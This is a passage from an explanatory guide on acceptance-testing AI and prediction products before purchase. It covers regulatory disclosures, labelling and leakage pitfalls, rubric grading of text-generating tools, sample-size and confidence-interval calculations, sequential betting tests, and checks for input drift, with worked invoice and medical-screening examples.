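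Most of the federal rule that removes this right takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, the audit office of Congress. The disclosures end on the same date, according to Nonalgorithmic. Pennic reports that companies will also no longer have to review and update the disclosures, so a hospital should save copies now.

The government's reason was that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few did but argues, as did some public comments on the rule, that the main readers were the staff who buy and oversee software. Their use of the disclosures is the one that matters for a buyer planning an acceptance test.

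Under the EU AI Act, a wider range of buyers is due to receive information, but the requirement does not yet apply. Article 13, as published in 2024, requires sellers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. An invoice checker for a small firm would probably not be classed as high-risk.

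An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The date is August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, which in the original Act included medical devices. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment delayed the duties and changed little else. Until those dates, a European buyer can't rely on the Act for this information and has to require it in the contract.

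### Running the test

Suppose a wholesaler receives 6,000 supplier invoices a year, some of which contain overcharges. Before the firm pays, a clerk checks every invoice above €5,000 against the original order. These make up 12% of all invoices, and the clerk has no time to check more. A seller offers a model that scores each invoice by how likely it is to contain an overcharge.

The firm should start by writing down the decision the model will inform. Here, the model's flags will determine which invoices the clerk checks each morning. So in the test, the model may use only what the firm knows on the morning an invoice arrives, may flag at most 12% of invoices, and must do better than the €5,000 rule.

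The licence costs €18,000 a year and the average overcharge is €150, so the model pays for itself if it catches 120 more overcharges a year than the present rule. The firm plans to test 600 invoices, a tenth of a year's total, so the pass mark is at least 12 more overcharges than the rule catches. The firm records the pass mark, the limit of 72 flags and the threshold before anyone runs the model. If the firm wants to choose its own threshold, it has to do so on separate invoices, or the test result will probably look better than it should, as in the Swiss breast-screening study.

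The firm then draws 600 invoices at random from the past 12 months. It keeps the scans of crumpled invoices and the foreign formats, because the model will have to process those too. Research often uses less representative samples. Nearly half of the datasets in Ong and colleagues' review came from public collections, population studies or earlier clinical trials, and they warn that such images may be of better quality than those in ordinary clinics and that disease may be more or less common in them. A hospital should also check that its sample includes enough patients from the groups it is most concerned about, since the MHRA recommends measuring performance in each group where possible.

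Two people now compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note. They must not see the model's scores, because they would probably look harder at an invoice the model had flagged and find more wrong with it. When they disagree, a third person decides.

A single person labelled the images in 29 of the 167 datasets that researchers used to measure the accuracy of AI eye products, and for about a third of the datasets the studies didn't report the number of graders. Some teams with a single grader asked for a second opinion only when the grader and the AI disagreed. This favours the product, because a second opinion can turn an apparent mistake by the AI into a correct answer, but nobody rechecks the cases where the grader and the AI made the same mistake.

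The evidence the graders use also matters. In most of the eye studies, they graded the same image the AI received, so disease that the image didn't show would count as absent. The wholesaler's reviewers use the delivery note, which the model isn't given, so they can catch an overcharge for goods that never arrived.

Next, the firm runs the exact version it would buy, with the settings it would use. If the seller has to run the model, the firm sends the invoices without the answers. The firm notes the version, the date and every invoice that gets no score. The MHRA also recommends a stress test of whether the product is fast enough for the service's normal workflow. Here, the scores have to arrive before the clerk starts work.

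The results fit in a spreadsheet with one row per invoice. Column A holds the invoice number, B is 1 if the reviewers found an overcharge and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the present rule would have flagged the invoice. D holds the model's score, and E is 1 if that score reaches the threshold and 0 if D is blank or below the threshold. The formula `=COUNTIFS(B:B,1,E:E,1)` counts the overcharges that the model flagged, and replacing `E:E` with `C:C` counts those that the present rule would have flagged.

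| | Present rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices flagged, out of 600 | 72 | 66 |
| Overcharges flagged, out of 40 | 18 | 28 |
| Correct invoices flagged | 54 | 38 |
| Flag rate | 12% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 42% |

The model is better on every measure, but it fails the test because it found only 10 more overcharges than the rule and needed 12. The 24 invoices that got no score because the software couldn't read the scans still count, since five of them were overcharges and the firm would have had to pay or check them as well. The seller might object that the firm should leave them out, because on the other 576 invoices the model found 28 overcharges and the rule found 15, and a lead of 13 would pass.

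It would be more useful to keep the €5,000 rule for any invoice that the model can't read. In this sample, that adds six checks and finds three more overcharges, which brings the lead to 13 and the flag rate to exactly 12%. But the firm thought of this only after seeing the results, so it should test the combined procedure on new invoices before accepting it. With only 40 overcharges in the sample, chance could easily shift the lead by two or three in either direction.

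Only 22% of the eye studies compared the product with human performance, and only 8% compared two or more products. Several manufacturers ignored invitations to independent comparisons or withdrew, some citing commercial reasons. A buyer choosing between products can run them all on the same 600 cases with little extra work, because labelling the cases takes most of the effort.

### Inputs that staff recorded too late

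A past record often contains more than staff knew when they made the decision. If the model uses information that staff entered after spotting the problem, it will do well in the test but be of little use in practice. Hellmeier and colleagues cite the Epic sepsis model as an example. It seems to have used orders for antimicrobial drugs as an input, although a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection.

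Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues showed that it is fairly easy to build a hospital model that appears accurate but mostly repeats what clinicians' actions already imply. The risk depends on the model's inputs. Nurses measure pulse and temperature in nearly every patient, so taking these measurements reveals little about what staff suspect. An order for a blood culture reveals more, because it suggests that staff suspect an infection.

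For the wholesaler, the danger is a "payment on hold" field that the clerk fills in after finding an overcharge. The firm has to reconstruct each invoice's record as it stood on the morning the invoice arrived. If its accounting software overwrites old values, the firm can blank out every field that might have changed since then and run the model again. A large drop in performance would suggest that the model relies on those fields. Some of them may contain legitimate information, though, and only a test on live cases can show whether the model was relying on that or on information added later.

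### Outcomes on record for only some cases

The wholesaler had its reviewers check a random sample. This is the best way to get labels, but it often isn't possible. A hospital can't go back and order a blood test for last year's patients, and a lender can't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Outcomes exist only for the cases somebody decided to investigate, and those cases are rarely typical.

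Suppose the wholesaler had used last year's records instead of the review. The clerk checked all 720 large invoices and found 180 overcharges, then checked one in 20 of the 5,280 small invoices, chosen at random, and found 11 more.

| | On record | Flagged by the present rule | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharges on large invoices | 180 | 180 | 140 |
| Overcharges on small invoices | 11 | 0 | 7 |
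| Sensitivity on the recorded cases | | 94% | 77% |
| Sensitivity if each small invoice counts 20 times | | 45% | 70% |

Each spot-checked invoice stands for 20 small ones, so the 11 overcharges found in the spot checks represent about 220. By that count, the present rule caught 180 of 400 overcharges and the model would have caught 280. Without this adjustment, the records suggest that the firm should reject the model, because the clerk checked few invoices beyond those the present rule selected and the rule therefore appears to catch nearly every overcharge. If the clerk had never checked a small invoice, no calculation could have revealed the mistake. A firm that expects to buy a model next year can start spot checks now.

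Past cases may also differ from future ones. If a tenth of last year's invoices came from abroad and the firm expects three tenths next year, each foreign invoice should count three times. A small foreign invoice from the spot checks would then count 60 times, so one such invoice could noticeably change the result.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, address the two problems together. They want to estimate a model's average error at a new site, ψ, using cases from an earlier site where only some outcomes are on record, and cases from the new site with no outcomes at all. They show that

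ψ = average over the earlier site's cases of [*p*_new(X) / *p*_old(X)] × [D / π(X)] × L

X is a case's inputs, and the first fraction is how common such a case is at one site relative to the other (3 for the foreign invoices). D is 1 if the outcome is on record and 0 if not, and π(X) is the chance that such a case has its outcome recorded (1/20 for the small invoices). L is the size of the model's error.

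The formula is valid only under four assumptions. Among cases with the same inputs, the decision to investigate must not depend on the outcome. The same inputs must imply the same chance of each outcome at both sites, which rules out concept shift. Every kind of case must have some chance of being investigated. The earlier site must have had enough of every kind of case that occurs at the new one. A buyer can't confirm either of the first two assumptions from the data, and the first is doubtful in medicine, because a doctor may order a test after noticing something that never enters the record.

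The weights usually have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates carry over into the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore add a second model, which predicts the purchased model's error from a case's inputs. They average its predictions over the new site's cases, then correct that average using the weighted cases with recorded outcomes. Errors in either the weights or the second model then affect the result much less if the other is accurate.

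They tested this on a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions across the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. In the main experiment, the patients were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes and chose which to hide, so they knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Estimates from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be far from the true error, as could those from the formula alone with estimated weights. At one hospital, the results were too uncertain to tell which method had the smallest overall error.

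Another experiment used real laboratory results, such as BNP, a marker of heart strain, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For BNP, correcting only for the missing results gave a significantly lower estimate of the model's error at two of the hospitals than correcting for both problems. The choice of method therefore matters, but we can't tell from this which estimate was right, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. In separate simulations, the researchers deliberately broke the assumptions. Every method, including their own, became increasingly biased when a hidden factor influenced both the outcome and who got tested, or when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

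A small buyer is unlikely to use this method itself, because it requires a statistician and case-level data from another site, which sellers seldom share. The method also estimates average error, so a buyer whose pass mark is a sensitivity would have to adapt it. The wholesaler's calculation is cruder, but the firm doesn't have to estimate the weight for small invoices, because it chose to check exactly one in 20.

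### Cases the seller has already used

A model usually does better on cases it learned from than on new ones. A buyer's past cases may be in the training data if the buyer once shared them for research or let the seller tune the model on them. For example, a hospital that tuned version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on a group of its patients can't usefully test the model on those same patients.

Public data is no safer, because the seller may have trained the model on it. Messidor, a well-known collection of eye photographs, appeared eight times among the datasets in Ong and colleagues' review, and other developers can train on it too. The best test cases date from after the seller finished training the model, so the buyer needs that date in writing. After an update, the buyer may have only a few weeks of such cases and must wait for more or accept a less certain result.

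### When the product writes text

A product that drafts letters or answers questions usually gives no score to compare with a threshold, and many different texts can be correct. The buyer can follow the same procedure but needs a *rubric*, a list of points on which people grade each text. Suppose a city wants a product that drafts replies to residents' questions about building permits. The city could collect 100 past questions, have the product draft a reply to each, and have people check whether the reply gives the right fee, whether it gives the right deadline, and whether every statement in it agrees with the city's rules. Yes-or-no questions work better than a mark out of ten, because graders differ in what they mean by a seven.

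The pass mark needs a separate limit for each serious kind of error. If the city only added up the points, a polite, well-organised reply with the wrong deadline could outscore a blunt one with the right deadline. The city can also take the replies its staff sent to the same questions, put them in the same format as the drafts, mix the two, and have people grade them without knowing which is which. This shows whether the product does better or worse than staff, who may also get deadlines wrong.

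Before relying on the grades, the city should check that its graders agree. Suppose two people each judge 100 replies. They both accept 80, both reject 8 and disagree on 12, so they agree on 88%. That sounds high, but each of them accepted 86 replies, and two people who accepted 86% at random would agree about 76% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders achieved:

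kappa = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.50, a product's result could depend heavily on who graded it. Graders usually fix this by discussing the replies they disagreed on, rewording the unclear items and trying again on new replies. If the seller offers a second AI model to do the grading, the city can run the same check by having people grade a sample too. It can then use the automatic grades only if they agree with the people's grades about as well as the people agree with each other.

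These products can also give different answers to the same question. If a product gets a particular deadline wrong 20% of the time, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while five runs have a 67% chance of revealing it at least once. The city should therefore ask each question several times, but it shouldn't count five runs of 100 questions as 500 independent cases. Each resident will receive only one of the possible answers, so the average error rate over all runs is the best guide to ordinary performance. For errors that could do serious harm, it's safer to count a question as failed if the product gets it wrong even once.

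Finally, the city should test the product through the interface its staff will use. Testers often prefer the interface for programmers because they can automate it, but the same model can behave differently in an app, which may add its own instructions, search tools and filters.

Suppose the city tests through the programmers' interface and finds a wrong deadline in one reply out of ten. The seller could object that the test bypassed the app's safeguards, and the city couldn't answer that without repeating the test in the app. The city can avoid this by asking every question in the app from the start, even if someone has to paste them in by hand.

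## How many labelled cases does a buyer need?

A buyer can often detect a bad model with a few dozen labelled cases, but confirming that a model is good takes hundreds, or thousands if positive cases are rare.

### Rejecting a bad model

Suppose a seller promises that its model gets 5% of cases wrong. The buyer labels 30 random cases, runs the model on them, and rejects it if it makes five or more errors. At the promised rate, one or two errors would be normal. The chance of exactly *k* errors in *n* independent cases, with a true error rate of *p*, is

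P(*k* errors) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* cases go wrong. The chance of rejection is the sum of this over five errors or more. In a spreadsheet, `=1-BINOM.DIST(4,30,0.05,TRUE)` gives the answer for a model that keeps the seller's promise, and changing the 0.05 gives it for worse models.

| True error rate | Chance that the buyer rejects the model |
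|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 15% | 48% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 25% | 90% |

The rule rarely rejects a model that is as good as promised, and it rejects a terrible one nine times out of ten. But a model with twice the promised error rate passes more than four times out of five. A stricter rule that rejects at three errors would catch that model 59% of the time, but would also reject 19% of models that perform as promised. The buyer needs more cases to catch more bad models while rejecting fewer good ones.

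### Certifying a good one

Passing a test of 30 labelled cases is weak evidence that a model will work locally. Even if the model makes no errors on those cases, its true error rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

A model with error rate *p* gets through *n* cases without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the buyer needs enough cases that a model with rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

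(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 5%, a buyer needs 59 labelled cases without an error. To show that it is below 1%, the buyer needs 299. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers. A buyer who will tolerate an error or two in the test needs a larger sample.

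| Errors allowed | Cases needed to support a rate below 5% | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The buyer has to choose a row before the test. If it plans for 59 cases, finds an error and then carries on to 93, it has given the model two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true error rate of 2% would get through 59 cases without an error only 30% of the time. A buyer can allow for this by planning a larger test that permits a few errors.

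### Putting a range around a result

The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, contains the true rates that are compatible with a test result. The 95% interval excludes a true rate if, at that rate, the chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher is less than 2.5%, or the chance of a count as low or lower is less than 2.5%.

Blum and colleagues used this method in the Swiss breast-screening study. The AI flagged 19 of the 21 cancers on GE images, a sensitivity of 90.5%. If its true sensitivity were 69.6%, it would still flag 19 or more about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98.8%, it would flag 19 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from 69.6% to 98.8%, so the AI might miss as few as one cancer in 80 on these images or as many as nearly one in three.

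For *k* successes in *n* cases, a spreadsheet gives the lower end with `=BETA.INV(0.025,k,n-k+1)` and the upper end with `=BETA.INV(0.975,k+1,n-k)`. The lower end is 0 when *k* is 0, and the upper end is 1 when *k* equals *n*. The wholesaler's model from the previous section caught 28 of 40 overcharges, so its sensitivity of 70% has an interval from 53% to 83%. In the 30-case test, five errors give an interval from 5.6% to 34.7%, which just excludes the promised 5%.

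Many reports use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / *n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it to evaluate language models with fewer than a few hundred cases. If a model makes no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the model were certain to be perfect. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse.

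Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to exact intervals, which are usually wider than necessary. In an acceptance test, the extra width is a minor fault, since it makes the buyer slightly more cautious.

When a buyer compares two procedures on the same cases, the cases where they disagree help show which is better. The wholesaler's model found 28 overcharges and the present rule found 18. Suppose the model found 15 that the rule missed, and the rule found 5 that the model missed. If the two were equally good, a split of 15 to 5 or better in the model's favour would happen about 2% of the time. The firm would then have fairly good evidence that the model finds more overcharges, but still wouldn't know whether the extra ones would cover the licence fee.

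### When positive cases are rare

Only positive cases provide information about sensitivity. Suppose a breast-screening service has 5 cancers per 1,000 screens and wants to show that a model misses fewer than 5% of them. The model must detect 59 cancers without a miss, which takes about 11,800 screens. The other 11,741 screens are far more than the service needs to measure specificity.

Few buyers have that many labelled cases. Two years of the Swiss programme yielded between 20 and 62 screen-detected cancers per type of machine. New York's trial of weapon scanners in the subway found no guns, so nobody could use it to estimate how many guns the scanners would miss.

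A sample that sounds large may contain too few positive cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, accepted retrospective studies with at least 10,000 screens or 100 screen-detected cancers. According to the review, 10,000 European screens contain about 50 cancers, enough to estimate the cancer-detection rate to within 0.14 percentage points. That may be precise enough to compare whole screening programmes. But if a model flags 45 of those 50 cancers, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 78% to 97%, which is too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

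### Adding positive cases on purpose

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's advice to makers of image-detection software, says that testing on live patients may be impractical when a disease is very rare. One alternative is to enrich the sample by adding cases already known to be positive.

Suppose the screening service takes 100 cancers from its archive and 300 random healthy screens. The model flags 90 of the cancers and 15 of the healthy screens, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. This test uses 400 cases, whereas an ordinary sample would need about 20,000 to include 100 cancers.

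In this sample, 90 of the 105 flags (86%) are correct. In ordinary use, with 5 cancers per 1,000 screens, the formula from the first section gives a positive predictive value of only 8%. The sample's flag rate is also misleading, at 26% compared with about 5% in ordinary use.

| Measure | Can the buyer read it off an enriched sample? |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC | Yes, if the chosen cases are typical |
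| Positive predictive value | No, but the buyer can calculate it from sensitivity, specificity and the local share of positives |
| Flag rate | No, but the buyer can count it on ordinary cases |
| Overall error rate and Cohen's kappa | No, because both depend on the share of positives |
| Match between predicted risks and actual rates | No |

*Development of a Machine Learning-Based Triage Score for Medication-Related Osteonecrosis* shows how large the last distortion can be. The score estimates the risk of bone death in the jaw after a tooth extraction for osteoporosis patients on certain drugs. The condition is rare, but 52% of the patients in the sample had it. In the highest of three risk groups, the figure was 83.5%, which the paper warns against treating as a real patient's risk. The score's predicted risks matched the outcomes almost perfectly, but only within the enriched sample.

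Sensitivity and specificity are also unreliable if the chosen cases are too easy. When researchers pick positive and negative patients separately, the positives tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the negatives unusually healthy, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. The paper cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated accuracy, measured on an odds scale, about threefold compared with studies that recruited all patients as one group.

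Even without such selection, sensitivity can change with the kind of patient. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. Cancer cases from a specialist hospital are therefore a poor substitute for a screening service's own cases.

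The positives and negatives also have to come from the same machines and the same period. When Schurz and colleagues paired cancer images from Philips machines with healthy images from GE machines, all three of their AI systems appeared better than they were. The reverse pairing made them look worse. The systems tended to give Philips images higher scores, so part of the apparent difference between cancer and healthy images came from the machines. Pairing older cancer images with newer healthy ones also inflated the results.

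The safest approach is to take every known positive from a fixed period, including the routine and doubtful ones, and draw the negatives at random from the same period and machines. This doesn't solve the selective labels problem, because the archive still lacks positives that nobody found.

### Testing subgroups

A buyer that wants the same assurance for each group of people needs a full-sized sample from each group. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5% in each of four groups, it needs 59 positives without a miss in each, for a total of 236. If it samples at random, the group with the fewest positives determines how many cases it must collect. If one ethnic group accounts for a tenth of the screening service's cancers, collecting 59 cancers from that group takes about 118,000 screens.

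According to the FDA, US rules for several kinds of image-detection software require manufacturers to test on enough cases from each important subgroup to calculate a confidence interval for it. A small buyer can ask for those results and use its own cases to test the model on the one or two groups that concern it most.

Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. The 30-case rule has only a 1.6% chance of wrongly rejecting a model that performs as promised, but if the buyer applies it to ten groups separately, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is about 15%. The buyer should choose the groups in advance and confirm any surprising result on new cases from the same group.

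### Checking results as they arrive

With ordinary statistical tests, checking the results after every few cases and continuing only if the answer is unclear makes false alarms much more common. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives figures for a researcher who repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate as data accumulate and stops at the first significant result.

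| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

One kind of early stopping is harmless. Under the 30-case rule, the buyer can stop at the fifth error, because the remaining cases can't change the decision. For a test with no fixed length, Ramdas and colleagues describe a method based on betting. The buyer bets imaginary money against the seller's promise:

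1. Before seeing any results, the buyer writes down the promised error rate, here 5%, and a bad rate that it wants to catch, here 25%. It starts with a stake of 1.
2. After each case, it multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at the bad rate, divided by its probability at the promised rate. An error multiplies the stake by 0.25/0.05, or 5. A correct answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79.
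3. It rejects the model if the stake ever reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk of a false alarm that the buyer accepts.

If the seller's promise is true, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.79, or about 1. Ville's inequality states that fair bets have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, however long the betting continues. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains this with a smaller target, where the chance of ever doubling your money in fair bets is at most one half. The buyer can therefore check the results after every case and stop at any time, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a model that is as good as promised.

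Suppose the model is wrong on cases 4, 9, 15 and 17. The first three correct answers reduce the stake to 0.49, and the first error raises it to 2.5. It is 4.8 after the second error and 7.3 after the third. The correct answer on case 16 lowers it to 5.8, and the error on case 17 raises it to 29, so the buyer rejects the model.

The buyer doesn't have to do this arithmetic during the test, because these settings always give the same limits.

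| Reject if this error | occurs by case |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 2 |
| 3rd | 10 |
| 4th | 18 |
| 5th | 26 |
| 6th | 34 |
| 7th | 41 |

The test rejects a model with a true error rate of 25% by the tenth case about 48% of the time, and by the 18th about 72% of the time. It is much less likely to reject a model that is wrong 10% of the time, because the stake usually shrinks. A buyer worried about both error rates can split the initial stake between two bets, one for each rate, and reject the model when the two bets together reach 20. The buyer has to choose the split before the test.

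A stake that never reaches 20 doesn't show that the model is good. To certify a model, the buyer can run the bet in the opposite direction, testing the assumption that the error rate is at least 5% by betting that it is 1%. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each error divides it by 5. A perfect model needs 73 cases to reach 20, compared with 59 in a test of fixed length, because the buyer can check the result at any time. Each error adds about 40 more cases.

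If the buyer bet on an error rate of exactly zero, a perfect model would again need only 59 cases. But a single error would reduce the stake to nothing, and no later evidence could restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

### What the guidance asks for

The samples recommended to researchers are much larger, because they are meant to give a precise estimate of performance. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), Collins, Ogundimu and Altman tested six published models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. They recommended at least 100 positive cases, and ideally 200 or more.

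Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because the right number depends on the model and the patients. To show how unstable small tests can be, they simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether Covid patients will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and the predicted risks were exactly right. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the share who appeared to deteriorate ranged from 0 to about 30% across studies.

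For this model they recommend at least 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate. Most of those patients are needed to check whether the predicted risks match outcomes. Estimating the AUROC to within about 0.05 would take only 347 patients. If a buyer's product shows flags but no probabilities, there are no predicted risks to check, so 347 is the more relevant figure.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, extend the guidance to measures that depend on a threshold. They suggest a 95% interval no more than 10 percentage points wide. For sensitivity, the number of cases required is

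*N* = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × *p*)

where *p* is the share of positives and SE is the standard error, here 0.1 / 3.92, or about 0.0255. With an expected sensitivity of 90%, this comes to 139 positives. If 43% of patients are positive, as in the Covid example, a hospital needs about 320 patients. At 5 cancers per 1,000, a screening service needs about 27,800 screens.

Whittle and colleagues add that researchers should use these calculations alongside the earlier ones, and only when there is a good practical reason for the threshold. The free program `pmvalsampsize` does the calculations and can also estimate the width of the interval for a sample the buyer already has.

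The table compares several targets with what small sites have been able to collect.

| | Positive cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | | |
| Minimum from Collins and colleagues | 100 | Varies |
| Covid model, from Riley and colleagues | 408 | 949 |
| Model of fainting risk in people eligible for blood-pressure drugs | 400 | About 8,000 |
| British audit of a tool that detects bleeding in the brain | 100–125 | Varies |
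| **Available** | | |
| Hospital test of a model that predicts drip failure | 48 | 145 |
| Two small US hospitals, sepsis over five and a half months | 19–102 | 11,215 |
| The wholesaler's invoices | 40 | 600 |

The fainting figures come from *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment*, which used a large database of patient records. The drip study, *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model*, tested its model at a second hospital and warns that 48 failures are too few for firm conclusions. The two US hospitals have a range because the study by Dutta and colleagues used more than one definition of sepsis.

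The British audit is a more realistic example for a buyer. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes how a company that reads scans for 44 hospital sites checked a tool it already used, on randomly selected scans from a four-month period. The company calculated that 100 to 125 confirmed bleeds would be enough to estimate how often the tool agreed with radiologists to within about 6 or 7 percentage points. Few hospitals would see that many bleeds in four months on their own, but several could pool their cases if they used the same version of the tool with the same settings.

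A site with 48 positives can still make some decisions. Suppose it needs a sensitivity of at least 80%. If the model catches 24 of the 48, the interval runs from about 35% to 65%, and the site can confidently reject the model. If the model catches 43, the interval runs from 77% to 97%, so the site can't be sure the model meets its requirement. The site could then look for evidence from similar sites, or use the model with a human check until it has more cases.

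### What these calculations assume

All these figures assume that the buyer drew its cases at random from those the model will handle. If the seller picks the 59 cases, a perfect score doesn't establish that the error rate is below any particular level. The cases must also be reasonably independent. Sixty invoices from three suppliers may contain only three layouts, and a model that misreads one layout will get all of that supplier's invoices wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary confidence intervals were also too narrow for grouped questions, such as several about the same passage, and that the standard correction didn't fix this in small samples. A buyer can avoid most of the problem by taking one invoice per supplier or one scan per patient, but must then give larger suppliers more weight when estimating the overall error rate.

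The labels also have to be correct. If 2% of them are wrong, a perfect model has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without an apparent error. Wrong labels distort the results even more when positives are rare. If reviewers mistakenly record cancer in 0.5% of the 11,741 healthy screens, they add about 59 false cancers to the 59 real ones, and a perfect model will appear to miss half of all cancers. It is therefore worth having a second person check every positive label, even if there is no time to recheck the negatives.

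The calculations assume that future cases will resemble those in the sample, and the conformal methods described later depend on a similar assumption. A larger sample from last year makes the estimate for last year more precise, but it doesn't show how the model will perform after a new scanner, a new kind of customer or a model update is introduced. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses a 95% confidence bound to decide which of a clinical AI's answers a hospital could accept without review, and concludes that certification on past data can't replace monitoring for errors after launch.

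## What can a buyer detect before any outcomes are known?

Before outcomes are known, buyers can run the model on their own cases and check its inputs and outputs. This can reveal a badly placed threshold, a broken data feed or a group of cases that get no score, but it can't show that the model's answers are right. Outcomes can take a long time to arrive, since a missed tumour may be found only at the next screening round and a borrower may default years into a loan.

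### Checks that need only counting

The simplest check is to compare the flag rate with the one the seller's figures imply. With *p* for the local share of positives,

flag rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity should flag 26% of cases at a site where 20% are positive, but only 11.6% where 2% are. In 500 cases at the second site, a buyer should expect about 58 flags, and the count should usually fall between 44 and 72, allowing for chance. A count of 150 would suggest that the threshold is wrong for the site. The Swiss programme could have seen the difference between its Siemens and Philips flag rates without knowing any outcomes. The flag rate can also rise when the model is working correctly. During an outbreak, a model that detects pneumonia should flag more scans because more patients have it.

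A buyer that knows its share of positives can also use the flag rate to work out limits on how well any model can perform. If 2% of cases are positive and the model flags 12%, at most one flag in six can be correct. If 20% are positive and it flags 5%, it catches at most a quarter of the positives. A normal flag rate is less informative because good and poor models can share it. Among 1,000 cases with 200 positives, two models might each flag 26%, with the good one flagging 180 positives and 80 negatives and the poor one flagging 100 positives and 160 negatives.

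The buyer should then break the scores down by device, site and patient group, and compare the median and the share above the threshold. If one device gives much lower scores than the rest, its positive cases may be falling below the threshold. But a cancer centre's scores should be higher than a screening clinic's, because more of its patients have cancer. Comparing similar patients, such as women in their fifties on each device, avoids some of the false alarms caused by such differences between patients.

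In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies suggest that hospitals record the characteristics of their images when they accept a model. Later changes in equipment, protocols or patients can then prompt the hospital to retest the model.

The buyer should use its own list of cases to calculate the share the model can't process, because the product's log may omit cases that never reached the software. At the Dublin hospital, for example, the hospital's own set-up kept most coronary scans from reaching it. A high share is a false alarm if the product is correctly rejecting cases outside its intended use, such as children's scans sent to a tool for adults.

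The buyer should check each input for blanks, unfamiliar codes and implausible values. American laboratories usually report blood glucose in mg/dL and British ones in mmol/L, so the American numbers are about 18 times as large. A model built on one unit will process values in the other incorrectly without producing an error message. Some software fills blanks with a typical value before the model runs, so the buyer should count them before that step or look for a suspiciously common value.

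Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, list other faults of this kind, including out-of-date values and tables that fail to link up. They warn that the size of a fault is a poor guide to the damage it does. A short delay in updating one important input may affect a model badly, even though a whole group of missing columns may hardly affect it.

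### Formal tests for a change in inputs

Simple counts can miss a change that is spread over many inputs. A statistical test can compare a batch of the seller's cases with a batch of local ones on all inputs together. One common kind, the permutation test, works like this:

1. Choose a measure of how different two batches are, such as the gap between their average ages, and calculate it for the real batches.
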